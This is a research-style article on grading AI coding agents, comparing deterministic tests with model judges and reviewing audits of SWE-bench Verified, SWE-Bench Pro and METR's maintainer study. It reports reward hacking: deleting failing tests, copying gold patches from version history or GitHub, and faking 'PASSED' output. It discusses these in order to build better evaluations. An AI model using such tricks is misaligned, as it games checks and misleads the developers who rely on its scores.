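# Deterministic Metrics and Model Judges for Verifying Open-Ended AI Work

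## How AI work is graded and what makes a grader good

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools such as a code editor or a web browser, reads the results, and repeats this until it reports that the task is finished. Agents now write software patches, proofs and research reports faster than people can read them, so developers leave most of the grading to software. The grade may determine whether a company ships a change, where a model ranks on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models), or what a model learns in training.

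Automatic graders are either deterministic checks or model judges. A deterministic check is a fixed procedure that always gives the same verdict on the same work. A model judge is a language model that reads the work and grades it. Choosing between them is hardest when the work is open-ended. A program can grade a multiplication problem by comparing the answer with the one correct number. But there are many acceptable ways to repair a program, and the person who requested the repair may not have considered many of the qualities that make one better than another.

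### One task and the questions it raises

Anthropic's January 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, gives an example in which an agent must fix a login system that accepts empty passwords. A grader could check whether the fixed code runs, whether it accepts the right password and rejects all others, even on inputs nobody thought to test, and whether it opens a new security hole. The grader could also check whether another programmer can read the code and whether it does what the user wanted. For example, the user may have wanted a helpful error message when a login is refused.

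Anthropic's example uses several graders, each checking something different. Two tests check that the system refuses empty and missing passwords. Three off-the-shelf tools scan the code for bad style, mismatched data types and common security mistakes. Another check looks in the system's log for a record of the blocked attempt, and a language model grades the quality of the code. Anthropic adds that most teams use only tests and one model judge. Even the full set has gaps. A patch that refused every password, right or wrong, would pass both tests and leave the expected record in the log, though the project's older tests would probably catch it.

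Most automatic grading of code draws on five methods. A unit test is a small program that runs the code on a chosen input and checks the result. For example, it might submit an empty password and check that the code rejects it. This shows definitively whether the code handles that input correctly, but not whether it handles others. Property-based testing checks a general rule, such as that only the stored password opens the account. A tool generates many random inputs and looks for one that breaks the rule. Any such input proves the code is wrong, and failing to find one makes an error less likely but doesn't rule it out.

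Static analysis examines code for flaws without running it. A linter flags suspicious patterns, and a type checker confirms that no function receives text where it needs a number. These tools can inspect lines that no test runs, but they find only the kinds of flaw their makers anticipated.

Formal verification checks a program by proof instead of by running tests. Someone writes a specification, a precise statement in logic of what the program must do. A person or a model then constructs a proof that the program meets the specification on every allowed input, and a proof checker verifies each step. The proof doesn't cover any requirement that the specification omits.

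A model judge receives the work, or a record of how the agent did it, along with instructions. The instructions are often a rubric, which is a list of criteria the judge grades one by one. The judge can assess things that nobody has managed to check with code, such as whether the variable names make sense, but it may grade the same file differently if it is run again.

### Why no program can check every program

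No tool can take any program and any specification and report whether the two match. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that no program can decide a nontrivial question about the behaviour of every program. A question is nontrivial if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, and behaviour means what a program does when it runs, as opposed to how its text looks. For example, a tool can easily check whether a program's text contains an if-statement, but no tool can decide, for every login program, whether it ever admits a wrong password.

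Suppose a tool could tell without error whether a program computes squares. For any program A, we could build a new program that first runs A and then returns the square of its input. The new program computes squares exactly when A eventually stops. The tool's answer would therefore reveal whether A stops, which no program can determine in general (the "halting problem"). The same argument works for any other behaviour.

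Rice's theorem concerns methods that must work on all programs, so a method can still succeed on particular ones. Tests try only a few inputs out of a number that is usually infinite or too large to cover. Static analysers approximate a program's behaviour, so their designers have to choose how many false alarms to accept in order to miss fewer real flaws. Proofs cover every input, but each program requires extra work, either to write the proof or to keep the program in a restricted form that makes a proof possible.

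All of this applies to properties that somebody has already stated exactly. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) contrasts these with the other kind, using two rules that a regulator might impose on a firm. A few lines of code can settle whether the firm keeps its logs for twenty-four months, but no amount of code can settle whether a disclosure is "adequate", because that requires interpretation. The difference has little to do with difficulty, since checking logs can be tedious and an inadequate disclosure can be obvious to anyone who reads it. Judging whether code is readable or users are satisfied also requires interpretation.

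### Validity, gameability and coverage

Graders as different as a test suite and a language model can be compared on three criteria. *Validity* is how well a grader's verdict reflects the quality people want. *Gameability* is how easily an agent can earn a good verdict without doing the intended work. *Coverage* is the share of relevant properties and situations that the grader examines. A grader can do well on one criterion and badly on another. A type checker, for example, is hard to game on types but has low coverage because it examines almost nothing else.

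*VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026), a proposal for building checks into agents, illustrates why coverage matters with a repair to a program whose timestamps lose their time zone. The patch applies cleanly, the file parses, and the tests for the edited lines pass. Although each edit is correct alone, three of the project's other tests then fail because they relied on the old format. A grader that ran only the tests for the edited lines would have accepted the patch. Even when every test passes, Afoud and Wu leave a model judge to decide whether the patch fixes the reported problem or only makes the test that came with it pass.

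An agent that works until its checks pass can game them. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) lists several ways, such as deleting the failing test, hiding an error message instead of fixing its cause, or solving an easier version of the problem that happens to satisfy the check. Developers call it reward hacking when an agent earns a high score in training or testing without doing what they intended. Agents can also exploit information left in their environment. Anthropic found that its model Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the version history from earlier attempts.

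People often confuse a grader's validity with its repeatability. A deterministic check returns the same verdict every time, which makes it feel trustworthy, but Afoud and Wu note that "determinism buys repeatability, not correctness". A check passes wrong work if its rule does not cover the error. In one of their experiments, an agent had to start from the birthplace of a man called Ignacio Esparza and work out the name of an Italian navigator's son. The correct answer was Sebastian Cabot. The agent found the birthplace but picked the wrong man at the second step, which led it to James Cook at the third. The deterministic checks passed at every step because the result was not empty and had the right type, no tool had failed, and the name appeared in a retrieved paragraph.

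Model judges can also be reliable without being valid. *Who judges the judges?* (2026), a study of automatic compliance monitoring, points out that a judge that marks every response as compliant is perfectly reliable and entirely invalid. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found milder cases in *Reliability without Validity*, which tested 21 language models as judges of paired answers and showed them each pair in both orders. Two models, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, repeated their verdicts almost perfectly, with a reliability above 0.95 out of 1. Yet both favoured an answer partly for its position in the pair. Their position bias was 0.192 and 0.125 respectively, where 0 means no preference and 0.5 means that position alone decides. Repeat runs would not have revealed this bias. It is not inherent in model judges, since the best models in the test had almost none.

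### False positives, false negatives and how to correct for them

A grader can accept bad work (a false positive) or reject good work (a false negative). Deterministic checks make both errors. When Anthropic ran its model Claude Opus 4.5 on the CORE-Bench benchmark, the model first scored 42%. A researcher then found, among other faults, that the grader was rejecting "96.12" because it did not match "96.124991…". After repairs the score was 95%, although part of the gain came from giving the model a less restrictive setup.

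The damage from a given error rate depends on how much of the work is good. Suppose a grader accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and an agent makes 1,000 attempts.

| Right answers among 1,000 | Right and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Total accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 360 | 60 | 420 | 14% |
| 50 | 45 | 95 | 140 | 68% |

Both rows use the same grader. An accepted answer is probably right on the easier tasks and probably wrong on the harder ones, because the harder tasks produce many more wrong answers that the grader could mistakenly accept. The second row applies to anyone who gives an agent a very hard problem and keeps whatever passes.

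The acceptance rate also misstates how good the agent is: 42% against a true 40% in the first row, and 14% against a true 5% in the second. If one knows the grader's error rates, simple algebra undoes this. Accepted work consists of right answers that the grader did not reject by mistake plus wrong answers that it let through, so

acceptance rate = true rate × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − true rate) × false positive rate.

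Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (acceptance rate − false positive rate) / (1 − false negative rate − false positive rate).

For the second row this is (0.14 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.10), or 0.04 / 0.80, which is 5%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges. The paper also shows when the uncorrected acceptance rate is too high or too low. For a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, the rate overstates the accuracy of any system whose true accuracy is below 75% and understates it for any system above that. This makes the differences between weak and strong systems look smaller than they are.

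The correction requires measuring the judge's error rates on work that people have also graded. In one setting, Lee and colleagues needed about 200 such examples to estimate the true rate with an interval less than ten percentage points wide. With a fixed number of human labels, it can be better to drop the judge and have people grade a sample directly. This was true of every judge they tried on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two chatbots' answers. On an easier benchmark, even a fairly small model was good enough to be worth using as a judge.

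When a grader barely separates right from wrong, the formula's denominator approaches zero and the estimate becomes unstable, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns. If both error rates are 45%, a change of one percentage point in the acceptance rate moves the estimate by ten. The formula also doesn't help when a judge finds no failures, because it has only a rate of zero to scale up. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that monitor transaction agents, reports one batch of conversations where this happened, and only independent human review could put a limit on how many failures the judge had missed.

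The formula assumes that the error rates measured on the human-graded sample also hold for the work under test. This limit matters especially for agents, because an agent that has learned which wrong answers the grader accepts will produce more of them, raising the false positive rate even though the grader hasn't changed. Even a perfect correction fixes only the average. It shows that about 95 of the 140 accepted answers are wrong, but not which ones.

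### Agreement above chance

Most tests of a model judge compare its verdicts with those of people or other judges and report how often the two agree. The raw percentage can mislead. In *AdversaBench* (2026), which tests models on prompts designed to make them fail, two judges agreed on 87% of cases. But one marked about 97% of the answers as failures and the other 90%, so they would have agreed about 87% of the time even if they had assigned verdicts at random at those rates.

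Cohen's kappa, the usual remedy, subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, so the two judges' score of −0.053 is slightly worse than chance. Smaller gaps between raw agreement and kappa are common. On MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers with human preferences attached, Norman and colleagues found that 85% raw agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Raw agreement exceeded kappa by at least 33 percentage points for all 21 judges they tested.

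Kappa also needs care because it falls when one verdict dominates, even if the judge is doing well. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their permissions, had people and Gemini-3-Flash look for the same violations. Kappa was 0.85 for violations involving file reads and −0.01 for tampering with the system's settings. Agents hardly ever tampered, so a few disagreements were enough to bring kappa down to about zero. For rare faults, reporting the two error rates separately is more informative than any single figure.

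High agreement between graders, however it is measured, does not establish validity, because graders can share the same mistakes. Rhodes asked four language models to sort rules into those that a fixed check can settle and those that need judgment. On rules taken from European and American regulation, kappa between pairs of models ran from 0.20 to 0.50. Far more detailed instructions raised it to between 0.55 and 0.69, but the models' answers came no closer to the reference labels. A language model also produced those labels, which weakens the result somewhat.

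### The case for deterministic checks first

People who build agents commonly prefer deterministic checks to model judges. Roitman writes, "Wherever a deterministic check exists, use it", and would keep model judges for criteria that no mechanical procedure can verify. Roitman ranks compilers, type checkers and tests as more reliable than model judges, and reserves expert human review for high-stakes decisions. Anthropic likewise recommends deterministic graders where possible and language models where necessary, with some human grading as a check on both. Its developer documentation lists code-based grading first, as the fastest and most reliable option.

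There are good reasons to prefer deterministic checks to model judges. A judge reads text that the agent wrote and may be swayed by its tone, which has no effect on a compiler. When a deterministic check fails, a developer can open it and see why. Deterministic checks are also cheaper. *Matter to Mechanism* (2026), a benchmark of AI-generated hypotheses in materials research, scores 2,645 hypotheses by formula in under 90 seconds on an ordinary processor, and estimates that using a model judge instead would cost $150 to $400 per run. In the pilot study by Afoud and Wu, deterministic checks produced eight of the nine corrections to an agent's work. The model judge's notable catch was a blank placeholder that an agent had submitted as its answer, which three lines of code could then detect automatically. Afoud and Wu suggest running a judge during development and turning whatever it keeps catching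 into a fixed check. Their study was tiny, with 47 runs on five questions and one small model. In informal trials with larger models, the judge proved useful because it rejected fluent answers that the evidence did not support and that every fixed check had let through.

Supporters of this view raise some of the difficulties themselves. *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use websites, relies mainly on deterministic checks, which matched its model judge 99.87% of the time. It also notes that somebody must write a specification for each task and that careless ones break easily. Its tasks leave little room for interpretation, so the near-perfect match is little evidence of how well such checks would grade a research report. Roitman is right that an agent cannot argue with a test, but it can still evade the test if it is able to delete it.

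Using a check wherever one exists requires knowing which criteria a check can settle. Rhodes's four models sorted clear cases almost perfectly. On the working rules of a deployed agent, however, they all erred towards code, and each classed between 29% and 71% of the rules that required judgment as mechanically checkable. People also make this mistake when a test exists for something close to what they care about.

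The careful version of the preference for deterministic checks is that their verdict deserves more trust than a model's on whatever they examine, and that judges should grade only the rest. It doesn't claim that the checks examine everything that matters. Evidence could count against this view. If tests often rejected correct patches, or if a judge agreed with experts more closely than a formula for the same property did, the order of preference would have to change, at least for that kind of work.

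## SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro: unit tests that reject correct code

SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses unit tests to grade a model's fixes for real problems in open-source software. Two successors, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, became the usual measures of coding ability in announcements of new models. In 2026, audits of both found that their tests often reject correct patches. Such findings would count against trusting deterministic checks first, so it matters how large the problem is and how people found it.

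### How the tests grade a patch

Each task comes from the history of a project on GitHub, a site where programmers publish and discuss code. Somebody reported a problem in a post called an issue, and a contributor fixed it with a pull request (a proposed change to the code) that included tests. The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and it must write a patch. It does not see the tests or the contributor's fix, which is called the gold patch.

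The grader applies the model's patch and runs two groups of tests. The first group fails on the old code and passes once the gold patch is applied, so these tests should show whether the model's patch fixes the issue. The second group, the regression tests, passes both before and after the gold patch and shows whether the model has broken something else. The model gets credit only if every test in both groups passes.

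Building a benchmark this way takes little work, because the contributors have already written the tests. But they wrote them to check one fix, often after a discussion that the model cannot read. OpenAI, in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The issue reports that a function ignores a setting called `copy`. While discussing the pull request, the developers decided to add a warning that the setting was unused and would be removed. The test therefore requires the exact text of this warning, including its version numbers, which nobody could work out from the issue.

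OpenAI asked 93 software developers to screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks for such problems. Three developers labelled each task, and OpenAI kept the most severe label. By this standard, 61.1% of the tasks had tests that might reject valid solutions, and 38.3% had descriptions that left too much open. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks and chose 500 of the remainder to form SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on SWE-bench to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests the screening removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

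### The February 2026 audit

By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up only six points in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any defect they reported.

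The reviewers found material defects in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description did not mention. Another 5.1% had various other defects.

The 59.4% applies only to the sample, which OpenAI chose from problems that o3 found hard. An unfair test can make a problem hard, so the sample was bound to contain a high share of them. The 82 defective problems are about 16% of the full set of 500. The other 362 may have defects too, but any test that o3 passed consistently is at least possible to pass. Even 16% matters at the top of the leaderboard, where a system that scores 80.9% fails about 95 problems. Defects in 82 could explain much of the gap between the best models and a perfect score.

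One of the defective tasks comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Its companion program pyreverse draws diagrams of a program's classes, and the task is to add the type hints missing from these diagrams. Type hints are notes in the code that state what kind of value is expected, such as text. The contributor who fixed this added a helper function named `get_annotation`, and the test file begins by importing a function with that name. If a model's solution has no function with that name, the import fails and Python stops before running any of the tests in the file, so the solution is rejected even if its diagrams are correct.

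The sympy task has a different fault. Its description covers one issue, but its tests cover three. Sympy is a library for symbolic mathematics, and the described issue concerns its function `nthroot_mod`, which looks for numbers x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a given number a when divided by p. The function missed the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. The original pull request fixed this issue and two others, and it also extended the function to non-prime values of p. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described issue but failed the tests for the other two.

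The sympy tests check behaviour that the project wanted, and a fuller description would make them fair. The pylint test depends on a name that doesn't affect the program's users. Adding the name to the description would let models pass, but it would also reveal part of the contributor's solution.

### Contamination: how a model can pass an unfair test

Some models passed these tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks, from the web framework Django, require a parameter named `edit_only` that the description does not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning included a reference to Django adding this parameter around version 4.1 and a prediction that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

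This is an example of contamination, which means that a model has seen a benchmark's problems or solutions in its training data. The projects behind SWE-bench are public, and many model developers train on them. To assess the extent of the contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach. All three could recall details of some tasks. GPT-5.2 reproduced one gold patch from a fragment of the task description. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task's description and fix, including line numbers, from the task's ID alone. Because GPT-5 could see the solutions, OpenAI used a judge model to check that GPT-5 had not revealed too much to the model it was questioning.

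Contamination makes unfair tests penalize some models more than others. A model that remembers the project's history passes tests that reject correct code written from the description alone. The false negative rate would therefore differ between the two models, so the correction for grader error rates described earlier would not fix a comparison between them.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination and no model had produced a complete gold patch.

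### SWE-Bench Pro and the withdrawn recommendation

Scale AI, a company that sells data and evaluation services to AI developers, designed SWE-Bench Pro to be harder and more clearly specified. Its public set has 731 tasks from 11 projects, and the patches are longer. According to Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*, human experts wrote a problem statement for each task and listed the required behaviour, without saying how to implement it. The best pass rate on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

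In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of this benchmark too, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed these tasks in two ways. In one review, AI agents explored each project, ran tests and studied failed attempts, several times per task, and a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This review found 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the 731. In the other, five experienced engineers examined each task and formed a view before seeing the automated analysis. They judged 249 broken, or 34.1%.

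OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Both reviews covered only the 286 flagged tasks, so any defects in the other 445 would add to the total. OpenAI sorted the defects into four kinds.

| Defect | What goes wrong | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests demand an implementation detail that the prompt does not state | Correct work fails |
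| Underspecified prompt | The prompt omits a requirement that the tests enforce and a reader could not reasonably infer | Correct work fails |
| Misleading prompt | The prompt contradicts the tests or points to the wrong behaviour | Correct work fails |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests check too little of the requested feature | Incomplete work passes |

One misleading prompt, about a program that writes tables of contents, gave exact spacing rules and examples that began with a single space before the first vertical bar. The hidden tests required two spaces, so they would reject code that followed the prompt exactly and might accept code that added a space by mistake.

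The engineers' labels overlapped with the agents' in 74% of the cases where the agents had identified a kind of defect. The two reviews differed most on low-coverage tests, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. Perhaps an incomplete patch that passes is easier to overlook because there is no failed run to investigate.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI's advice to use SWE-Bench Pro lasted five months, and that OpenAI published its findings without saying which tasks it had judged broken. Other researchers therefore cannot check those judgments or recalculate old scores with the broken tasks excluded. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to come with an audit trail that includes the hidden requirements in its tests and a separate score on any cleaner subset.

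### Datacurve's audit of the tests' verdicts

In May 2026, two months before OpenAI counted broken tasks, the startup Datacurve counted wrong test verdicts. It drew 30 tasks at random from SWE-Bench Pro and ran ten model configurations on each task three times, for about 900 trials. A model judge decided whether each patch solved the problem, and Datacurve compared the judge's answers with the test results. VentureBeat reported that Datacurve found 24% false negatives and 8.5% false positives. Datacurve rounds these figures to 25% and 8% on its website.

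Both percentages must be shares of all trials, because VentureBeat also reports that about a third of all the verdicts were wrong, and 24% and 8.5% add up to 32.5%. VentureBeat's wording suggests instead that the tests rejected 24% of correct patches and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones, but then the overall share of wrong verdicts would have to be between 8.5% and 24%.

On that reading, the tests are less accurate than the percentages make them seem. Suppose the tests passed half of all trials. Then 41.5% of trials were correct and accepted, and another 24% were correct but rejected, so 65.5% were correct. The tests would have rejected 37% of the correct patches (24 out of 65.5) and accepted 25% of the wrong ones (8.5 out of 34.5). Whatever the pass rate, they would have understated the share of correct patches by 15.5 percentage points (24 minus 8.5).

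No person confirmed the judge's verdicts in the audit, so a lenient judge could have produced some of the apparent false negatives. The 900 trials also cover only 30 tasks. Eight tasks whose tests rejected every correct patch would be enough to produce the 24%, and another random sample might have contained five or twelve such tasks. Still, OpenAI later used a different method and judged a similar share of tasks to be broken.

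Datacurve also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was launching a rival benchmark, DeepSWE, with 113 tasks written from scratch for 91 open-source projects. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, describes DeepSWE's graders as hand-written programs that check what the software visibly does, not how the code is built. When Datacurve ran the same kind of audit on 30 DeepSWE tasks, it found 1.1% false negatives and 0.3% false positives. This near-perfect agreement between the judge and the tests suggests that the judge does not overrule tests at random. But Datacurve wrote the tasks and tests and set up the judge, which makes agreement more likely. It has published the tasks and the records of every run, so others can repeat the comparison.

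The audit also found that some agents passed by copying the answer. SWE-Bench Pro gave each agent a copy of the project with its full version history, including the later commit that contained the gold patch. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 looked up the patch there in more than 12% of the reviewed runs, which accounted for about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and about 18% of Opus 4.7's. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did so. Better tests would not have caught this, because the copied patch is correct code. Either a grader has to read the record of the agent's actions, or the benchmark's makers have to remove the patch from the version history.

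### Tests that depend on an unstated name

The pylint fault is common enough for researchers to measure separately. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, built a static analysis tool that lists every name, file path and exact string a test depends on and checks whether the task description gives it. On held-out examples, 89.2% of the dependencies the tool flagged were real problems, and it found 92.9% of all the real problems.

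Ding applied the tool to SWE-Milestone, a benchmark with 98 graded tasks called milestones and 35 published runs. In 25 of the milestones, at least one test depended on a name or path that the description neither stated nor implied. Units of code with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, against 48.4% for comparable units without one. Those units might have been harder, so Ding also ran an experiment on the reference solutions, which are correct by definition. Withholding one hidden name from the reference stopped the tests from compiling in 126 of 128 cases.

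In four other benchmarks, the extent of the problem depended on how the tasks were prepared. It affected a third or more of the tasks where the descriptions came from release notes or language-model summaries, and close to none where people had screened the tasks or written them to suit their tests.

A correct solution can fail when a test imports a name that the task never states. Stating the missing names can fix this, but a list of function names can amount to an outline of the solution, as the pylint task showed. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) tested hints that revealed only the names of selected functions and other identifiers. Giving a model more names did not consistently help it solve more tasks, and the best choice of names varied with the model and the benchmark.

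### Whether the errors change the rankings

Scores that are too low may still be good enough for choosing between two agents, as long as the better agent scores higher. A test that rejects nearly every agent's code lowers all the scores by a similar amount. Ding found that removing the affected tests left SWE-Milestone's ranking largely intact, although scores changed within individual projects and the tests had favoured agents that reproduced the original names.

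Rankings at the top of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard are more fragile because the scores are so close. According to *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026), the two leading entries each solved 396 of the 500 tasks, and six more were within 14 tasks of them. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) used two model judges to flag tests that required more than the task description, then relaxed those tests and regraded the old patches. The results below count every patch that changed from fail to pass on a flagged task as a success.

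| Entry | Tasks solved | Solved with relaxed tests | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar Foundation Agent, Claude Opus 4.5 | 396 | 437 | 1 (tied) | 3 |
| Live-SWE-agent, Claude Opus 4.5 | 396 | 434 | 1 (tied) | 4 |
| TRAE, Doubao Seed Code | 394 | 439 | 3 | 1 |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 384 | 438 | 6 (tied) | 2 |

Relaxing the tests can only raise a score. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) corrected the opposite error, accepting incorrect code, by adding stricter tests to SWE-bench Verified. Of 11,041 previously accepted patches from the top 30 agents, the new tests rejected 2,184, or 19.8%. The leading agent, TRAE, fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and dropped to fifth place, while live-SWE-agent rose from second to first.

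So TRAE gains from one correction and loses from the other, and live-SWE-agent does the reverse. A fair ranking would need both corrections, which are hard to combine because a stricter test can easily reject correct code. *SWE-ABS* had to fix its own new tests on 53 tasks because they were too narrow. A lead of two or three tasks on this benchmark is no basis for choosing an agent. Ding's finding better supports conclusions about agents whose scores are far apart.

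### Why it took models and people to find the faults

Benchmark makers automatically check that their tests fail on the old code and pass with the gold patch. An unfair test passes this check because the contributor wrote it for the gold patch. To expose the fault, someone has to find a different patch that the tests reject and recognise that it is correct, which requires reading the description and deciding what it reasonably asks for. Ding's tool comes closest to an exception, because a program can check whether a name is missing from a description. It would not reveal whether an incomplete description implies some behaviour that the tests require.

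As models improved, they became a good source of alternative patches. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes how Scale AI and Reflection AI repaired the benchmark after the audits. One agent compared each task's instructions with its tests and gold patch without running any code. Separately, four strong agent setups attempted every task, and a model judge attributed each failure to either the agent or the task. This second method flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which the first had missed.

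In one of these tasks, an agent had to list the applications installed on a Mac. The instructions were to use the folder's name if an application's name could not be read. Two of the setups did so and reported "Sample.app". The test required "Sample", because the gold patch removed the ".app" ending, a step the instructions did not mention. Such a gap is hard to notice from the instructions alone but becomes obvious once a sensible solution fails.

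The models also flagged some tasks wrongly. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours checking the flags on 200 tasks and rejected them on 45. Most of the rejected flags were for instructions that supposedly gave away the solution. When an engineer rewrote an instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch had to solve the task from the new text. Dan and colleagues kept the change only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

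They repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, together 66% of the benchmark. That figure is not comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because many of the repairs only changed files that control how the grader runs. In 141 tasks, the main defect was that the tests enforced requirements missing from the instructions. Other faults were unrelated to what the tests required. For example, 44 runs by two models failed because the agent had edited a data file that the grader also needed to edit, so the grader could not apply its own changes.

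Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, and every task is solved by at least one leading model. Some of the rise from 80.3% on the old version must come from newer models and the removal of 89 tasks, but the repairs clearly contributed. Dan and colleagues examined 27 tasks with rewritten instructions. Every agent setup had failed 18 of them before the change, and all the leading systems now solve 15.

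The new version also prevents some cheating that the old grader allowed. The old grader ran the tests in the agent's own working environment, so an agent could replace the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED" and get full marks without changing the code. The new grader copies the agent's patch into a clean environment and runs the tests there. The new version also blocks access to GitHub. One leading model had copied the published solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and with GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those 351.

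SWE-Bench Pro V2 still uses tests to determine the final grade. Model judges and engineers first decided whether each test fairly reflected its task, and every patch is then graded by the same tests. This supports preferring deterministic checks only when someone has audited them. If code fails an unaudited test written for one contributor's patch, the failure is weak evidence that the code is wrong, and a careful human or model reviewer may have good reason to overrule it.

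A wrong patch that passes is harder to catch than a correct patch that fails, because someone can investigate a failure, while the wrong patch looks like any other success. Dan and colleagues discarded 33 tasks whose tests checked too little or checked incidental details. In one, an agent could pass with a cache that never stored anything, since the tests covered only what happened when the cache failed. The engineers wrote no new tests for such tasks, and their blind trials could show whether a correct solution passed but not whether a wrong one would. The hidden tests also don't cover everything a project's maintainers look for, and maintainers reject some patches that pass every test.

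## METR's maintainer study: code that passes its tests and is still refused

The maintainers of an open-source project decide which proposed changes to merge into its official code. They apply a stricter standard than the tests because they will have to maintain the code afterwards. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, published *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. METR asked maintainers to review patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests.

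### How the maintainers reviewed the patches

METR recruited four active maintainers to review 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Two maintain scikit-learn, one maintains Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one maintains pytest (a testing tool). The patches came from Epoch AI's earlier runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

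METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project as it stood when the issue was open. A maintainer reviewed the patch on GitHub like any other contribution, and either accepted it or requested changes and gave a main reason. The maintainer also estimated, from 0 to 100%, how far the patch had progressed towards being mergeable.

The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a patch, which matters because reviewers judge code more harshly when they know AI wrote it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how willing they would be to accept, without asking for more explanation, changes that had passed all the automatic checks. For refactors, which reorganise code without changing its behaviour, 146 respondents rated the AI-written version lower and 21 rated it higher.

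METR made the review easier on the agents by removing leftover debugging files from their patches and asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which a contributor would normally have to supply.

METR counted patches that failed the benchmark's tests as refused. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 such patches, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where a valid patch had failed the tests, fewer than the audits of SWE-bench Verified might have suggested. The 31 patches were not a random sample, and one in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%. Even that rate would raise the average share of tasks with a mergeable patch by only about eight percentage points, much less than the gap METR found.

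### Human patches as a measure of noise

Maintainers disagree with each other and change their minds, so some refusals are weak evidence of a patch's quality. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 of the human-written gold patches, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them.

METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 68%. If maintainers would merge a model's patches on 34% of the tasks, its normalised score is 34/68, or 50%. The test-based score stays the same, because every gold patch passes the tests.

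Before this adjustment, the models' merge rates were on average 34.9 percentage points below their test scores. Afterwards the gap was 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. The two gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and produced a mergeable patch on about 23%. So the maintainers accepted roughly 39% of the AI patches that had passed every test, compared with 68% of the human ones. METR says that about half of the passing patches would be refused even after allowing for noise. These averages give a slightly lower figure of around 42%.

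Dividing by 68% is a special case of the earlier correction for a grader's error rates, with the maintainers as the grader. It assumes that the maintainers wrongly refuse 32% of good patches, whoever wrote them, and never accept a bad one. If they sometimes accept bad patches, the models' true rate is lower than the normalised score and the gap is wider.

The baseline is also uncertain because it rests on 47 patches, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. The true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. The normalised gap would be about 16 points at 54% and 29 points at 80%, so there would still be a gap across that range.

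Most of the refused gold patches seem to have needed only finishing touches. On average, the maintainers rated gold patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable, and they rated about 85% of them at 80% or more. METR repeated its comparison with a looser standard, counting an AI patch as a success if it passed the tests and a maintainer rated it above 80%. The gap before normalising was still 23.8 points, so maintainers' fussiness about the last details cannot explain it.

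### The August 2025 pilot

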